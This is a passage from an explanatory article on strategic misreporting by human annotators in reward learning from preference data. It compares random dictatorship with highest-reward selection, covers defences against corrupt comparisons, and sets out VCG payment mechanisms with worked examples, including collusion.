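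The two results differ in how the developer uses the rewards. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that the model chooses between responses with the Bradley–Terry probabilities, so a response with a slightly higher reward is only slightly more likely. The Borda argument assumes that training pushes the model towards the response with the highest reward. If a model with the eleven voters' rewards answers queries about all three pairs equally often, it gives x 13 times in 33, y 12 times and z 8 times. These are the same frequencies as under the earlier rule that draws two options and one voter at random. If two yxz voters bury x below z, the model gives x 11 times, y 12 times and z 10 times. Those voters get their second choice less often and their last choice more often, with no change to their first. They gain only if the developer then picks the response with the highest reward, which is now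 y.

A developer could therefore remove this motive for burying by letting the model vary its answers according to the rewards, but the model would often give responses that most annotators like less. Random dictatorship and its equivalents can also result in low total utility, and Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the loss has no upper limit when a small group cares intensely about something that most people mildly oppose.

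Losses were smaller in four collections of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and responses from language models. Most people in the kidney and food data agreed on the direction of their preferences and differed mainly in how strongly they held them. But some of the 2,387 annotators of language-model responses would have been worse off than with a model that answered at random, whether the method was random dictatorship, pooled training or maximising total utility.

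### Motives and payments

None of these results shows that annotators misreport in practice. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that some might misreport to spread their own views, but they don't report a case. Kim and colleagues calculated the best misreports for people who had rated films without that aim. An and Du list robustness to strategic manipulation as an open problem in this field.

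Some annotators probably have more reason to answer strategically than others. A crowd worker who makes a few hundred of a very large number of comparisons has little influence on the model and may never use it, so carelessness seems a more likely problem than strategy. An organised group that can send a company large amounts of feedback has more to gain from strategy, as does a business that wants a model to recommend its products.

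Some researchers protect training against bad data without considering anyone's motives. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe methods designed to limit the damage when some fraction of the comparisons is corrupt. Such methods could also help with careless or malicious annotators, whom a strategyproof rule does little to stop. But when people sincerely disagree, a minority's honest answers may look much like corrupt ones.

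Payments can also encourage honesty. Several proposals that Kleine Buening and colleagues cite extend the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, in which each person pays for the loss that her report causes to the others. Suppose one annotator would pay $5 to have response a instead of b, and two others would each pay $2 to have b. The mechanism chooses a and charges the first annotator the $4 that the other two lose. If a were worth only $3 to her, she could still get it by claiming $5, but she would pay $4, so honesty is her best strategy.

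Payments get around the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem because the mechanism relies on the assumption that everyone values money in the same simple way, which rules out most of the preferences the theorem allows. However, payments don't lead to the Condorcet winner. In the example, two of the three annotators prefer b, but the mechanism chooses a because a has the higher total value.

Groups can also cheat the mechanism. If two annotators who each value a at $1 both claim $5, a beats b, which a third annotator values at $4. Neither of the two pays anything, because a would still win if only one of them had reported. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments often impractical. Annotators expect the developer to pay them, so any charges would probably have to come out of their wages.

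An and Du review attempts to learn payment rules with neural networks, mostly for auctions. During training, a search looks for each participant's most profitable misreport, and the network is penalized for the gain the search finds. A weak search underestimates this gain, so a rule that seems to reward honesty in training may fail against a participant who searches harder.
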